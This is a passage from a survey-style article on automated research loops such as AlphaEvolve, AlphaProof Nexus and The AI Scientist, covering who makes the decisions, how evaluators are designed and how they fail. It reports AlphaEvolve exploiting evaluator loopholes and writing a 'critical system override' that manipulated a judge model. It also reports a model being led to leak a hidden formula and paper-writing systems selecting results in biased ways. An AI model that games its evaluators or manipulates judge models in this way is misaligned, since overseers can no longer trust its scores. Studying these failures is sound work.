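A fifth task was to search an unsorted list with several queries at a time, and the agents reduced the expected number of rounds by a factor of up to 2.57.

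Little of the 290-fold reduction in arcsine's cost came from Lean. The agents first searched a restricted form of arcsine that ordinary computers can simulate, where tests took seconds. That stage reduced the cost to 4.15 × 10^5, about 1/260 of the cost of the 2018 design. Lean then allowed the agents to use other kinds of gates, which reduced the cost by a further 11%.

The three scientific simulations are better evidence for the method, because nobody could have tested programs of that size by running them. The comparisons were also stricter. For the enzyme, the researchers first added recent improvements from other papers to the best published result, which roughly halved the computation required, and then measured their own gain against that baseline.

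In the fusion task, the main reduction in computation came from a physical rule that at most two electrons can share a point. The earlier program allowed for every arrangement of electrons that its qubits could represent, including impossible ones with many electrons at the same point. The agents' program uses the rule to cut the number of steps by a factor of 12.8, while each step takes only 1.4 times as much computation. The enzyme result relied more on earlier work. Other researchers had already suggested mixing two ways of storing numbers, and the agents found a way to do it that improved the program.

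Several teams worked on each simulation, all using Gemini 4. A shared wiki held the best verified program for each problem, reusable proofs, and notes on dead ends. Every four hours, agents from different teams met in an online forum to criticise proposals and suggest new ones. An idea from the forum counted only once someone had proved it worked, so a team could build on another's program without trusting it. In the chemical task, the lead passed between teams eight times, and the largest single reduction, 34%, began as one team's forum proposal, which another team refined and proved.

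Shirobokov and colleagues traced each improvement to the source of its main idea. On average, 61% of the reduction came from within a team, 24% from the forum and 15% from the wiki. These shares don't show how far the teams would have got alone, because a team might later have found an idea it couldn't borrow. In a small comparison by NVIDIA, eight AVO agents that exchanged programs every four hours produced kernels 4% to 13% faster than the best of eight isolated agents.

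That seems to conflict with SwarmResearch, where keeping agents separate helped. Perhaps sharing is most useful for refining a good design, while separation helps agents find a different one. DeepMind's teams also chose their own methods and tools, which may have kept their ideas varied.

Google (2026) reported in August that agent teams running on Gemini 3.7 Flash had also settled seven open problems in mathematics and computer science, including Knuth's Cycles Conjecture, which they proved in Lean.

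### Training the model during the search

ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover, the previous record holders in the AutoEvolver comparison, instead keep a fixed loop and train the model while the loop runs. TTT-Discover comes from *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues published in January 2026, two months after ThetaEvolve.

In an ordinary loop, the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, never change. The model learns from earlier attempts only through the few programs in its prompt. ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover add reinforcement learning to this loop. The model writes a batch of candidates, the evaluator's scores provide the reward, and a training step adjusts the weights to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. If programs with a numerical optimiser keep scoring higher than programs with hand-placed circles, the model starts to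 write optimisers even when its prompt doesn't contain one.

Each system adjusts the reward to suit a search. ThetaEvolve penalises replies that repeat earlier programs. TTT-Discover gives extra weight to the best candidates, because one excellent solution is worth more than many good ones. The model doesn't gain control of the search, though. Chen and colleagues point out that a fixed rule in TTT-Discover still picks which earlier solutions to extend.

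ThetaEvolve matched the best known circle packing with an open model of 8 billion parameters. TTT-Discover improved on the first AlphaEvolve paper's bounds for the Erdős and autocorrelation problems. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of training, because the models and budgets also differed. ThetaEvolve tested this effect directly by running the same loop with and without weight updates on four problems, and training improved the results.

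Scores at this level don't require training, however. Claude Code scored slightly higher than all three without weight updates, though it used a much stronger model and had access to the web. On circle packing, Beck and colleagues' loop matched ThetaEvolve, also without training its small model.

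## Which decisions do people still make, and how much do they matter?

Even when a coding agent runs the whole search, people give it a problem and a way to score the answers. The table shows who made each of six decisions in the main systems. "Software" means the model and its scaffold together.

| System | Chose the problem | Set the search space | Built the evaluator | Ran the experiments | Stopped the run | Judged the result |
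|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | People | People, through the skeleton | People | Software | People | Evaluator, then mathematicians |
| AlphaEvolve | People | People, through the starting program | People | Software | Preset target or budget, or the user | Evaluator, then experts |
| AlphaProof Nexus | People | People, through the Lean file | People or Gemini wrote the statement, and Lean checks the proof | Software | A finished proof or a preset limit | Lean, then experts |
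| The AI Scientist | People chose the field, software the question | People in the first version, mostly software in the second | Developers built the model judges, software wrote the tests | Software | Software, within preset limits | The authors, then human reviewers |
| Co-Scientist | People | People, through the research goal | Google built the model judge | Laboratory scientists | Computing budget | Laboratory scientists |
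| Robin | People chose the disease, software the mechanism | Software, which proposed the drugs | FutureHouse built the model judge, software proposed the laboratory test | Laboratory scientists | People | Software and people |

In every row, people chose at least the general subject and helped judge the result. The rows differ in when people did most of their work, which was before the run for FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and AlphaProof Nexus. As *AgentDiscover* (2026) points out, a loop needs no human intervention when the candidate and the evaluator are both programs, but someone has to write the evaluator first.

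With the other three systems, people decide less at the start and do more at the end. For the workshop test, Lu and colleagues gave The AI Scientist only the workshop's broad theme, then filtered its ideas, experiments and drafts by hand. FunSearch's cap sets didn't need this filtering because the skeleton could produce only valid ones.

Novikov and colleagues write that in AlphaEvolve the human defines the "What?" and the system figures out the "How?". In practice, people also helped with the "How?". For some matrix sizes, the team got better results by putting its own ideas into the starting program, such as adding randomness to the evaluation, although the 4×4 result came from a simple starting program. Most of the new mathematical results in the 2025 paper were on problems suggested by two outside mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, who also advised the team on how to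 formulate them for AlphaEvolve.

### What a better formulation adds

Gideoni and colleagues found that simple methods did about as well as ShinkaEvolve on most of nine problems. They then kept the methods the same and changed one of the problems, an uncertainty inequality.

The inequality concerns a function f and its Fourier transform f̂, which describes f as a mixture of waves. Let A(f) be the smallest distance from zero beyond which f is never negative. If f is symmetric around zero, and neither f nor f̂ is positive at zero, then A(f) and A(f̂) can't both be very small:

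A(f) × A(f̂) ≥ C

The problem is to find the largest C for which this always holds. Each function gives an upper bound on C, so a search looks for one that makes the product small.

Nobody can search through all functions. The formulation that AlphaEvolve used, which came from an earlier mathematics paper, allows only functions of the form

f(x) = (α₀H₀ + α₁H₄ + α₂H₈ + α₃H₁₂) e^(−πx²)

Each H is a fixed polynomial in x, and the search has to find the coefficients α. These functions are their own Fourier transforms, so A(f) and A(f̂) are equal. The condition f(0) = 0 fixes one coefficient, which leaves only three numbers to find. Mathematicians had reached a bound of 0.3523 this way. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods improved it to 0.3521.

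Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight coefficients instead of four. This made the polynomials harder to compute with, because the leading coefficient doubles with each degree, from 4,096 for H₁₂ to about 268 million for H₂₈, the highest polynomial in the new version. So they rescaled the polynomials to make every leading coefficient 1. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482. Search alone had lowered the bound by 0.0002, and the new formulation lowered it by another 0.0039, roughly 20 times as much.

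A language model might well have proposed adding more coefficients, but the original evaluator accepted only the first few, so the model could not have used the idea within the loop.

The researchers also tried the opposite, making three other problems narrower than usual:

| Problem | Added restriction | Best result with it | Best result without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles (higher is better) | No radius above 0.1 | 2.514 | 2.636 |
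| Second autocorrelation problem (higher is better) | Functions with 10 steps | 0.868 | 0.896 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | Functions with 10 steps | 0.3824 | 0.3809 |

ShinkaEvolve and the simple methods finished within about 0.001 of each other on each restricted problem. But these restrictions were artificial, and a harsh enough restriction will spoil any search. The uncertainty inequality is better evidence, because researchers were using the narrow version in their own work. It is still only one problem, and a favourable one, since every method had already reached the same answer. On the kissing number problem, the results differed widely, so the methods hadn't all reached the limit of the formulation.

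*AgentDiscover* cites another comparison that supports the same conclusion. Researchers gave 30 fixed search strategies equal budgets, and none was reliably better than a simple baseline across models and problems.

A model can sometimes widen the search if the evaluator allows it. Claude Code did so on the Erdős problem by adding steps to its functions, but only after the researchers nudged it.

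### What hints add

People also influence a search through the prompt. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing 26 circles includes the record to beat and several hints, such as placing larger circles in the middle and using a standard optimiser to set the radii. Gideoni and colleagues compared it with a minimal prompt containing only the task, the validity check and the time limit. ShinkaEvolve reached the best known packing in all three runs with the standard prompt and in one of three with the minimal prompt.

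Six runs are too few to be sure of the effect. If the four successes had fallen at random among the six runs, there would be a 20% chance that all three runs with hints succeeded.

The same hints made the simple methods slightly worse. Repeated sampling fell from 2.632 to 2.626, and sequential sampling from 2.636 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the prompt after seeing the system's mistakes, so the advice corrects errors that other methods may not make.

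Another kind of help did work for repeated sampling. When the researchers supplied a function that calculates the best possible radii for any set of centres, 1,000 samples were enough to match ShinkaEvolve's packing. A layout of 26 circles has 78 numbers, and with the radii calculated, the model's program has to search only for the 52 coordinates of the centres. If two systems receive different help of this kind, the better score may be weak evidence of a better search method.

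Georgiev and colleagues saw the effect of expertise on a much wider range of problems, though they did not measure it with repeated runs. They report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when its user was an expert on the problem. It tended to keep the gist of an expert's advice and make the most of it. With practice, the team also got better at writing prompts.

Their most striking example concerns Nikodym sets in a q × q grid whose coordinates follow the arithmetic of a finite number system. A Nikodym set must contain, for every point in the grid, all the other points on some line through that point. The aim is to leave out as many points of the grid as possible. When q is a square number, a known construction leaves out about q^(3/2) points.

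AlphaEvolve first left out only about q log q points. The team ran it again, adding only that a construction leaving out on the order of q^(3/2) points was possible. It immediately began finding sets that left out a fixed fraction of q^(3/2) points, and eventually matched the known size. For q = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, the number of points left out rises from about 94,000 to about a million.

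The hint gave a higher target but no method. Telling Claude Code the circle-packing record had a similar effect. But the team could give its hint because mathematicians had already solved the problem. Nobody knows which target is achievable on an open problem, so an expert's hints may be less useful there.

### Designing the score

Experts often have to redesign the score as well. One problem Georgiev and colleagues tried was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. The obvious score, the number that touch, rates a near miss no higher than a wide gap. A score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster.

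Some of the team's other choices were less obvious. When they wanted a rule that works for every size, they showed AlphaEvolve the best solutions only for small sizes, which worked better than showing it more. For geometric problems, it helped to vary the number of points and the dimension within a single run.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments in three months, an average of about 70 per person per month. They rarely ran only one experiment per problem. Typically, a mathematician started several short runs, changing the set-up after each, before letting one run for days.

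One mathematician wanted a small number of flat cuts that together slice every edge of a shape. AlphaEvolve made no progress because the score changed only when it found a solution with one cut fewer. The mathematician asked whether they could add partial scores, and a member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested rewarding sets of five cuts that slice nearly every edge. The mathematician thought counting the sliced edges was natural, but warned that slicing 99% of them is a very different problem from slicing all of them. The team member then proposed a large penalty for missed edges, which would allow gradual improvement while still favouring complete solutions. This conversation required knowledge of both the mathematics and AlphaEvolve.

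### How an evaluator makes the model's job easier

Once people have formulated the problem and chosen how to score solutions, the model's job is much easier than a researcher's. Suppose a model working alone on a 1,000-step project gets each step right 99% of the time. If it never corrects its mistakes and any mistake ruins the result, it succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts.

If a much worse model runs in a loop and only one in 1,000 of its suggestions is an improvement, 5,000 suggestions will still include at least one improvement 99.3% of the time. If the evaluator can detect it, the loop can store it and start searching for the next one.

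The model only has to produce a good suggestion every so often. The scoring function is the same in round 5,000 as in round 1, so the model doesn't have to keep track of the goal. It doesn't have to detect its own errors, because a broken program fails the test and the best earlier program is still in the database. The scaffold keeps the search going by prompting the model repeatedly.

Novikov and colleagues believe AlphaEvolve can keep going for so many rounds, despite language models' false statements, because it uses programs for scoring. They contrast it with Co-Scientist, which expresses both its hypotheses and its criteria in ordinary language.

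An evaluator sustains a search only if something keeps calling it. In circle packing, Claude Code had an evaluator but still stopped well short of the record until the researchers stepped in.

### Models that write evaluators

The AlphaEvolve interface in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* lets a user describe a problem in ordinary language. An assistant then drafts the problem statement, the starting program and the evaluator. A second model checks the draft for known loopholes, and the user tests it quickly before starting an expensive run. Mathematicians who rarely write code could use AlphaEvolve this way.

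The first drafts were sometimes wrong, partly because users often left out details of the problem. When a user asked for a change to one function, the assistant sometimes damaged the rest of the evaluator. Loopholes also kept appearing during runs. The user still had to decide whether the score measured the right thing.

*AgenticEvolve* (2026) hands a smaller part of the work to the agent. The official evaluator stays fixed, but its test cases for the bin packing and scheduling tasks are hidden, so the agent creates its own to try out ideas between submissions.

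*VeriEvolve* (Li, Yuksel et al., 2026) went further and had models write the official evaluator. Its tasks come from MCPMark, a set of tests for agents that work with files, databases and websites. Experts had spent several hours writing each task and its checking program. In VeriEvolve, one model reads only the task's instruction and starting files, then describes correct outcomes, plainly wrong ones and near misses. Another model writes a program to tell them apart. This program stays fixed while the system uses its scores to improve an agent's instructions.

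The models produced evaluators for all 30 file tasks, and these agreed with the experts' programs on all 141 invented outcomes. On 122 new outcomes from agents attempting the tasks, the evaluators agreed with the experts' programs on 113, wrongly accepted three and wrongly rejected six. Their scores were still good enough to guide improvement. A weaker agent went from completing 6 of the 30 tasks to 18, and a stronger one from 27 to all 30.

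The system compared each wrong acceptance with a stronger agent's outcome, looked for differences that mattered to the instruction, and added checks for them. This removed all three errors.

However, the researchers knew about these errors only because the experts' programs had caught them. They also used those programs to select evaluators that were accurate enough, and for database tasks only 15 of 21 passed. Li and colleagues note the same limitation in other recent systems with changing evaluators, which still rely on a benchmark, a proof checker or human judgement. Research is also harder than these tasks, where the instruction already describes a correct outcome.

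### Translating conjectures into Lean

In mathematics, Lean can check a proof without human help, but not whether the formal statement means what a mathematician intended. A small mistake in translating the statement into Lean can turn a hard conjecture into an easy one.

Tsoukalas and colleagues had Gemini translate 492 open questions about integer sequences into Lean. AlphaProof Nexus first had to prove that each sequence's formal definition gave the correct first few terms. This check could not detect errors in translating the conjecture itself, so people reviewed the results. The 44 successes are the proofs whose statements the reviewers judged correctly translated and previously unproved.

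People make similar mistakes. The original wording of Erdős problem 125 asked about the "density" of a set of numbers. AlphaProof Nexus found a proof for the usual meaning, which requires the set's share of the numbers up to N to approach a single value as N grows. The proof exposed an ambiguity, and the statement now uses lower density, the lowest value the share keeps returning to. AlphaProof Nexus solved that version too.

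Sometimes only the person who posed a problem can say what they meant. AlphaProof Nexus solved a problem by the mathematician Ben Green for real-valued functions, but Green told the team he had meant complex-valued functions. Numerical calculations then suggested a counterexample to the intended version. The team wrote it in Lean, and AlphaProof Nexus proved that it worked.

### Choosing the problem

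The systems that choose their own questions do so within a field that people have specified, such as machine learning for The AI Scientist. In *Closing the Empirical Loop*, AI agents developed three cognitive science studies of human participants, taking each from the initial question to a complete manuscript. People launched and monitored the experiments and chose the final version of each figure, and experts reviewed the manuscripts.

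People still decide which conjectures to pass from the programs that propose them to the programs that try to prove them. Programs have proposed mathematical conjectures for decades. One of them, Graffiti, proposed a conjecture about networks in 1996, and AlphaProof Nexus proved it 30 years later. AlphaEvolve's experiments also helped researchers formulate two variants of the graph reconstruction conjecture, which is about recovering a network from partial copies of it, and AlphaProof Nexus proved one of the variants. Tsoukalas and colleagues see an opportunity to join the two kinds of program into a single loop.

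## What happens when the evaluator is wrong?

Suppose a loop produces 10,000 candidates, and 10 of them are real improvements. The evaluator passes all 10, but it also wrongly passes 1% of the rest. That adds about 100 false results, so only about one in eleven passing candidates is real. A second, independent check with the same error rate would cut the 100 false results to about one. If the second check shares the first one's flaw, all 100 will pass again.

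A loop can compound an evaluator's error because it builds new candidates from those that scored well. A program that scores well through an error goes back into the prompt and the model writes variations on it, so one false result in an early round can have hundreds of descendants.

Random errors can also mislead a search, even if they average out to zero. Suppose 50 candidates are equally good, and each score has a standard deviation of 2 points, meaning that about two-thirds of the scores fall within 2 points of the true value. The highest of the 50 scores is on average 2.25 standard deviations, or about 4.5 points, above the true value. With 10,000 candidates, the gap grows to about 7.7 points. The best score can therefore keep rising as the search tests more candidates, even if none is better than the first.

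### Evolved scaffolds that lost to a simple vote

Gideoni and colleagues saw this happen when they used loops to design scaffolds, which here are short programs that call a model several times to answer one question. The model was GPT-4.1-nano, a small one, and the questions came from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Each search picked the scaffold that scored best on the 2024 questions, and the researchers then tested it on the 2025 questions. They compared these scaffolds with one they wrote by hand, which asks the model the same question five or ten times and takes the most common answer.

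ShinkaEvolve, an older program called ADAS and plain repeated sampling all chose scaffolds whose accuracy fell by more than 10% between the two years. These scaffolds all did worse than the majority vote on the 2025 questions. Those questions were probably harder, but the majority vote's accuracy fell by only about 5%, and no search had selected it for its score.

Luck can explain the difference. The searches scored each scaffold on only three passes through the questions. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation to 0.5% would take more than 60 passes. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of passes, so three passes leave a standard deviation of about 2.2%. The best of 50 equally good scaffolds would then score about 5% too high, which is roughly the size of the unexplained fall.

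When the researchers ran the chosen scaffolds ten times instead of three, the scores on the 2024 questions dropped as well. The apparent differences between ShinkaEvolve and repeated sampling disappeared. A single run of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 49% chance of beating a single run of the scaffold from repeated sampling.

The remedy is to test every scaffold with a few repetitions, then re-test the top 20% with more. This takes about half as much computation as testing all of them thoroughly. With re-testing, repeated sampling found a better scaffold than any earlier search had, and that scaffold performed about as well as the ten-answer vote.

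Picking the best of the re-tested candidates inflates the winner's score again, though by less. If ten equally good candidates are re-tested and the standard deviation of their scores is now 1 point, the winner still looks about 1.5 points better than it is. The final score should therefore come from another fresh test, for which Gideoni and colleagues recommend at least 300 answers, which here means ten passes through 30 questions.

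Ranking scaffolds by average score can also put the wrong one first. In their example, one scaffold always scores 20%, while another scores 12% in nine runs out of ten and 100% otherwise. The second has the higher average, 20.8%, but loses to the first in nine runs out of ten. They therefore rank a scaffold by the chance that one run of it beats one run of each rival.

### Loopholes in mathematical evaluators

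Re-testing filters out candidates that scored well by luck, but a candidate that exploits a fault in the evaluator will score just as well the second time. Georgiev and colleagues describe several cases of this from their work with AlphaEvolve.

One of AlphaEvolve's tasks was to find how few triangles a network can contain, given the share of its possible links that are present. The known answer is a curve made of arcs that bulge upwards. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 networks, each giving a point on or above the curve. The evaluator joined the points with straight lines and gave a better score for a smaller area underneath.

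But a straight line between two points on a bulge passes below it, through combinations that no network can have. AlphaEvolve placed its points to cut off as much of the bulges as possible, and scored better than the true answer. The researchers recognised the mistake because they knew the true area. On an open problem, they could have mistaken the same score for a new record.

The corrected evaluator used two facts about the curve: it never falls as links are added, and its slope never exceeds 3. From each point, the evaluator drew a level line to the left and a line with a slope of 3 to the right, then measured the area below all of these lines. This area always includes everything under the true curve, so no choice of points can score better than the true curve. AlphaEvolve then converged on the right curve.

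In another task, AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated integrals numerically. Such estimates use the function's values at a limited number of points, so they can be badly wrong if the function changes sharply between them. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function and an impossibly high score. Georgiev and colleagues say that if they tried the problem again, they would allow only functions made of flat steps of fixed width, a restriction that had worked well on similar problems.

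Rounding caused other loopholes. When the task was to make infinitely long cylinders touch, small numerical errors far from the centre could have made nearly parallel cylinders count as touching, so the evaluator counted only contacts inside a cube with sides of length 100. For some problems about functions, the team found that a fast evaluator that rounded its numbers was less reliable than a slower one that used exact fractions.

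Closing a loophole can also rule out valid solutions. In a problem about points and lines, a computer that rounds its numbers can't distinguish a point exactly on a line from one just beside it. The team made the check exact by allowing only points with whole-number coordinates and lines whose slope and intercept are fractions, but some arrangements of points and lines can't be built under these restrictions.

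### Correct scores that mislead

An evaluator can calculate every score correctly and still not measure everything people want to know. In a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the aim is to place as few rectangular tiles as possible on an n × n grid so that each row and column has exactly one uncovered square. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a method that works for every n, but scored it only when n was a perfect square. Its method found the best tiling for all the perfect squares they tested, but only sometimes for other sizes.

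In a case that was harder to spot, AlphaEvolve had to choose N numbers with few different sums and few different products, in arithmetic that wraps around at a prime p. With the known construction, the larger of the two counts is about N^1.5. With p around a billion and N around 32,000, AlphaEvolve's sets brought it slightly lower.

The researchers concluded that this advantage came from the small size of N and would disappear as N grew. It depended on log log N being small, and log log N grows extremely slowly, from about 2.3 when N is 32,000 to only 5.4 when N is 10^100. No practical experiment could have tested sizes large enough to show this, so people had to work out why the sets did well.

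An unexpected score can also mean that the researchers are wrong. In a problem about polynomials, Georgiev and colleagues thought they knew exactly which pairs of numbers satisfied a certain inequality for every polynomial, and expected AlphaEvolve to confirm it. AlphaEvolve's results suggested that more pairs worked. The researchers then realised they had overlooked one of the problem's conditions, that the polynomial's roots must add up to zero. They turned the new results into two conjectures, which another mathematician later proved.

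### Exact proofs of the wrong statement

Luck and rounding don't affect whether Lean accepts a proof, but the formal statement may not match the question. The ambiguity over "density" in Erdős problem 125 also affected the first part of problem 741. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that AlphaProof Nexus first solved that part with the usual definition of density, then solved it again after the wording changed to "upper density".

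Some sets have no density in the usual sense, because their share of the whole numbers up to N doesn't approach a single value as N increases. For example, the share of numbers that begin with the digit 1 is about 11% up to 999 and 56% up to 1,999, and it keeps swinging between these levels. This set has a lower density of 1/9 and an upper density of 5/9.

The choice of definition can make a problem much easier. A proof can rule out positive density in the usual sense by showing that a set's share never converges. Ruling out positive lower density is harder, because the proof must show that the share keeps returning arbitrarily close to zero.

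Wrong statements are likely to be overrepresented among those the system proves, because a translation error often makes a problem trivial. Suppose 5% of 500 statements contain an error, and half of these become easy to prove, while the system can prove only 2.5% of the correct ones. It would then prove about 12 statements of each kind, so half of its proofs would be worthless. So it matters that experts on the team checked the statement of each Erdős problem after the system solved it.

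Lean was much better than the model judge at catching bad proofs. The judge gave top ratings to drafts that left the hard part in one unproved lemma or cited invented results, and instructions not to hide the difficulty this way didn't prevent it. Lean accepted none of these drafts as finished, because they still had the placeholder "sorry" in place of each missing proof.

A Lean draft marks the gaps in a proof, whereas a reader of an ordinary written proof has to find them, either by noticing that the whole argument depends on one confidently stated claim or by looking up a result that turns out to be invented. Mathematicians who worked with Tsoukalas and colleagues found even some failed attempts useful, because they could concentrate on the unproved parts without rechecking the rest.

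### How a loop can manipulate a model

When the evaluator is a model, a loop may also find wording that sways it. Georgiev and colleagues saw this in an experiment with a logic puzzle. Three guards stand in front of doors that hide $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third tells the truth only when the question is about the prize behind the first door. A player can ask two yes-or-no questions before choosing a door.

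AlphaEvolve had to write a program that asked the questions, and a cheap language model played the guards. The score was the average prize over all 36 arrangements of guards and doors. Within minutes, AlphaEvolve found a strategy that guarantees $110 if the guards follow their rules. The strategy earned only $83 on average because the language model made mistakes on questions such as whether it would say "yes" if asked something else.

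Clearer wording raised the average to $94. AlphaEvolve then started writing questions that told the guards to break their rules. The final version contained a "critical system override" that ordered every guard to answer truthfully, and the evaluator gave it the full $110 even though it no longer solved the puzzle.

Something similar happened in a game where AlphaEvolve's programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function by asking a cheap model about it. The model had instructions not to reveal the function, but certain questions made it state the formula. The team restricted the answers to "yes" and "no", which stopped the leak. Many answers were still wrong, especially for complicated functions.

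Both experiments used cheap models, and stronger ones may be harder to fool. Still, the tournaments in Co-Scientist and Robin also reward whatever persuades a model. AlphaEvolve manipulated the guards without being told to, because programs that did so scored higher.

### Errors that reviewers of AI-written papers miss

The automated reviewer used with The AI Scientist is weak at rejecting papers. When Yamada and colleagues tested it on papers from 2025, it accepted 52% of those the conference had rejected, while random decisions accepted 50%. Its advantage over chance came from papers the conference had accepted, of which it accepted 83%, compared with 52% for random decisions.

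The automated reviewer's wrong acceptances matter most when good papers are rare. If a system writes 100 papers and 5 are good enough for the conference, the reviewer would accept about 4 of the 5 and about 49 of the other 95, so only one in thirteen accepted papers would be good enough.

A reviewer who sees only the paper also can't tell how its authors chose the results. Luo and colleagues looked for selective choices in the second version of The AI Scientist and in Agent Laboratory, another system that writes papers. They invented a task so that the models couldn't have seen it in training. Each example was a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determined whether the right answer was "accept" or "reject". A rule could require, for instance, exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place.

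In one experiment, the systems had to choose four of 20 datasets on which to test their method. The datasets ranged from very easy to very hard, but had random names and appeared in random order. The systems could see the best earlier score on each dataset, which was higher for easier ones. They tended to choose either datasets with high earlier scores or the first few on the list. Neither is a good scientific basis for choosing, and picking datasets with high earlier scores makes a new method's results look stronger than they would on harder data. But the systems did not favour datasets on which their own methods did well.

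The systems also chose measures arbitrarily. Their choice could depend on the order in which the task description listed the measures, and they sometimes replaced one that the user had asked for. Luo and colleagues found no evidence that the systems deliberately reported only the measures that made their results look good.

The most serious problem was that Agent Laboratory, like The AI Scientist, favoured experiments with good test results. This is the best-of-50 problem on a smaller scale. With 1,000 test examples and a true accuracy of 70%, measured accuracy has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If five methods are equally good and their errors are unrelated, the top scorer will look about 1.7 points better than it is, on average. The same test data can't correct this, because the system has already used it to choose the method.

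Such problems are easier to detect with records of the whole process. In the auditing test by Luo and colleagues, the logs helped a model find poorly chosen datasets, misused measures and selection based on test results. The code helped it find methods that differed from their descriptions. They recommend that journals and conferences require both logs and code for AI-generated research. Even with both, their automated auditor was wrong about a quarter of the time, so it is better suited to choosing papers for closer inspection than to giving a final verdict.

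### What each kind of evaluator can miss

| Evaluator | What it can miss | Example | A check that helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | A formal statement that doesn't match the question | "Density" in two Erdős problems | An expert compares the two |
| Exact computation | Failure outside the cases tested | Tilings scored only on perfect squares | New cases, or a general proof |
| Simulator or numerical estimate | Rounding errors, and differences from the real system | Irregular functions that fooled the integration method | Exact arithmetic, or measurements in real use |
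| Benchmark | Luck, and methods that suit only the test questions | Scaffolds for the AIME | Repeated runs and fresh questions |
| Model judge | Persuasive errors, and wording that manipulates the model | Proof drafts that cited invented results | Sources, code and logs |
| Laboratory experiment | Mistakes in analysis, and differences between the test and the disease | Two very different estimates of ripasudil's effect | Independent analysis, and a different kind of test |

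A search can use a fast evaluator while it runs and a strict one at the end. For a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest object that can pass through a corridor with corners, Georgiev and colleagues estimated the volume of AlphaEvolve's best shape at 1.84. A rigorous calculation guaranteed a volume of at least 1.81, which still beat the estimated 1.77 for the better of two earlier designs. But the strict check has to come early enough, because if every high-scoring candidate exploits errors in the fast evaluator, a check at the end will reject them all and the search will have wasted its computation.

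Simulators need a check of their own against the real world, such as the measurements Google made after deploying AlphaEvolve's scheduling function.

Laboratories test far fewer candidates, so they produce fewer false results, but they still have to allow for luck. If a laboratory tests ten useless drugs and each has a 5% chance of appearing to work, there is a 40% chance of at least one false success. Repeating the experiment for every drug that seems to work reduces this to about 2.5%. Repeating helps much less if the test itself is faulty. For instance, repeating the Robin team's test on retinal cells with the same bacterial particles could give the same misleading answer.

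## Do the results show that reasoning models already have research autonomy?

Loops have produced new mathematics from models that only answered prompts. This might suggest that a model that reasons well can already do research if a program keeps prompting it. Testing that idea requires a model that reasons well but has no training to act, and few of the models in these systems fit that description.

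### Which models had agent training?

Companies often advertise how well a model works as an agent, but they rarely publish how much of its training was for that purpose.

| System | Model | What its developer has said about agent training | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | Codey | Nothing, since it was built to complete code | Wrote one short function at a time |
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro | Google presented Gemini 2.0 as able to use tools and suited to agents | Wrote edits |
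| Co-Scientist, first version | Gemini 2.0 | The same | Wrote, reviewed and ranked hypotheses |
| ThetaEvolve | A DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters | DeepSeek trained it on reasoning written by a larger model | Wrote edits |
| Robin | o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach o4-mini to use tools | Wrote and judged hypotheses |
| The AI Scientist, second version | Claude Sonnet 4 for the experiments | Anthropic marketed it for coding agents | Wrote code within fixed stages |
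| AlphaProof Nexus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google marketed it for agents | Revised proofs after reading error messages |
| AutoEvolver, CORAL and AVO | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic marketed it for long agent tasks | Ran most of the search |

ThetaEvolve is the clearest test of reasoning without agency. It trained its model further during the search, but only to write better single edits. The model matched the best known circle packing without having to manage the search itself.

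Gemini 2.0 may have had some agent training, but it had little chance to use that training in AlphaEvolve, where it could only return an edit. Opus 4.6, by contrast, chose what to read, test and keep, so when it completes a search, the success could be due to its reasoning, its agent training, or both.

### Three explanations

Reasoning models may already have the ability to do research, with a loop only giving them the time and memory to use it. If so, a short, general scaffold should be enough, and it should also work on questions for which nobody has defined a score.

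Alternatively, the ability may come from the loop and the people who wrote it. If so, results should depend heavily on the evaluator and the problem formulation, and get much worse without them. Models that could never manage a project themselves should still make discoveries when the program around them manages it.

Companies may instead have given models this ability through agent training. If so, newer models should be able to run searches that earlier models that reason well can't, even with the same scaffold and score.

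FunSearch fits the second explanation best. Its language model, Codey, was nearly always wrong and couldn't have run a project, but the search loop around it beat a mathematical record. Random mutations did much worse in the same loop, so the model contributed something the rest of the loop couldn't.

In AlphaProof Nexus, the basic agent solved all nine Erdős problems in the comparison when it used Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none when it used either of two smaller Gemini models. A simple loop was evidently enough for a strong model, at least on these problems, but the loop alone can't explain the success. The comparison doesn't settle whether the stronger model's advantage came from better reasoning or better agent training. Either way, people chose the theorems and Lean checked the proofs.

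A weak model can still succeed if it doesn't have to run the search itself. The small model gpt-oss-20b matched the circle-packing record in a fixed loop that kept only the best program. In CORAL, where the model runs the search, MiniMax M2.5 stopped far below that record.

Even a trained agent can fail to apply knowledge it has. Claude Code stopped at a circle packing of 2.50 until the researchers told it the record. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) found a similar problem in biology in *LabBench*. They took 20 decisions from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics, gave agents the evidence available at the time, and asked what to do next. They graded each answer on 20 to 22 points drawn from what the laboratory had decided. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, earned about 41% of the points.

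The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they already had the relevant knowledge. This partly supports the latent explanation, but whoever writes such a hint has to know what the agent is overlooking. The grading also assumes that the laboratory made the best choice, though a different experiment might have worked just as well.

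### TasteVal: choosing experiments for another agent to run

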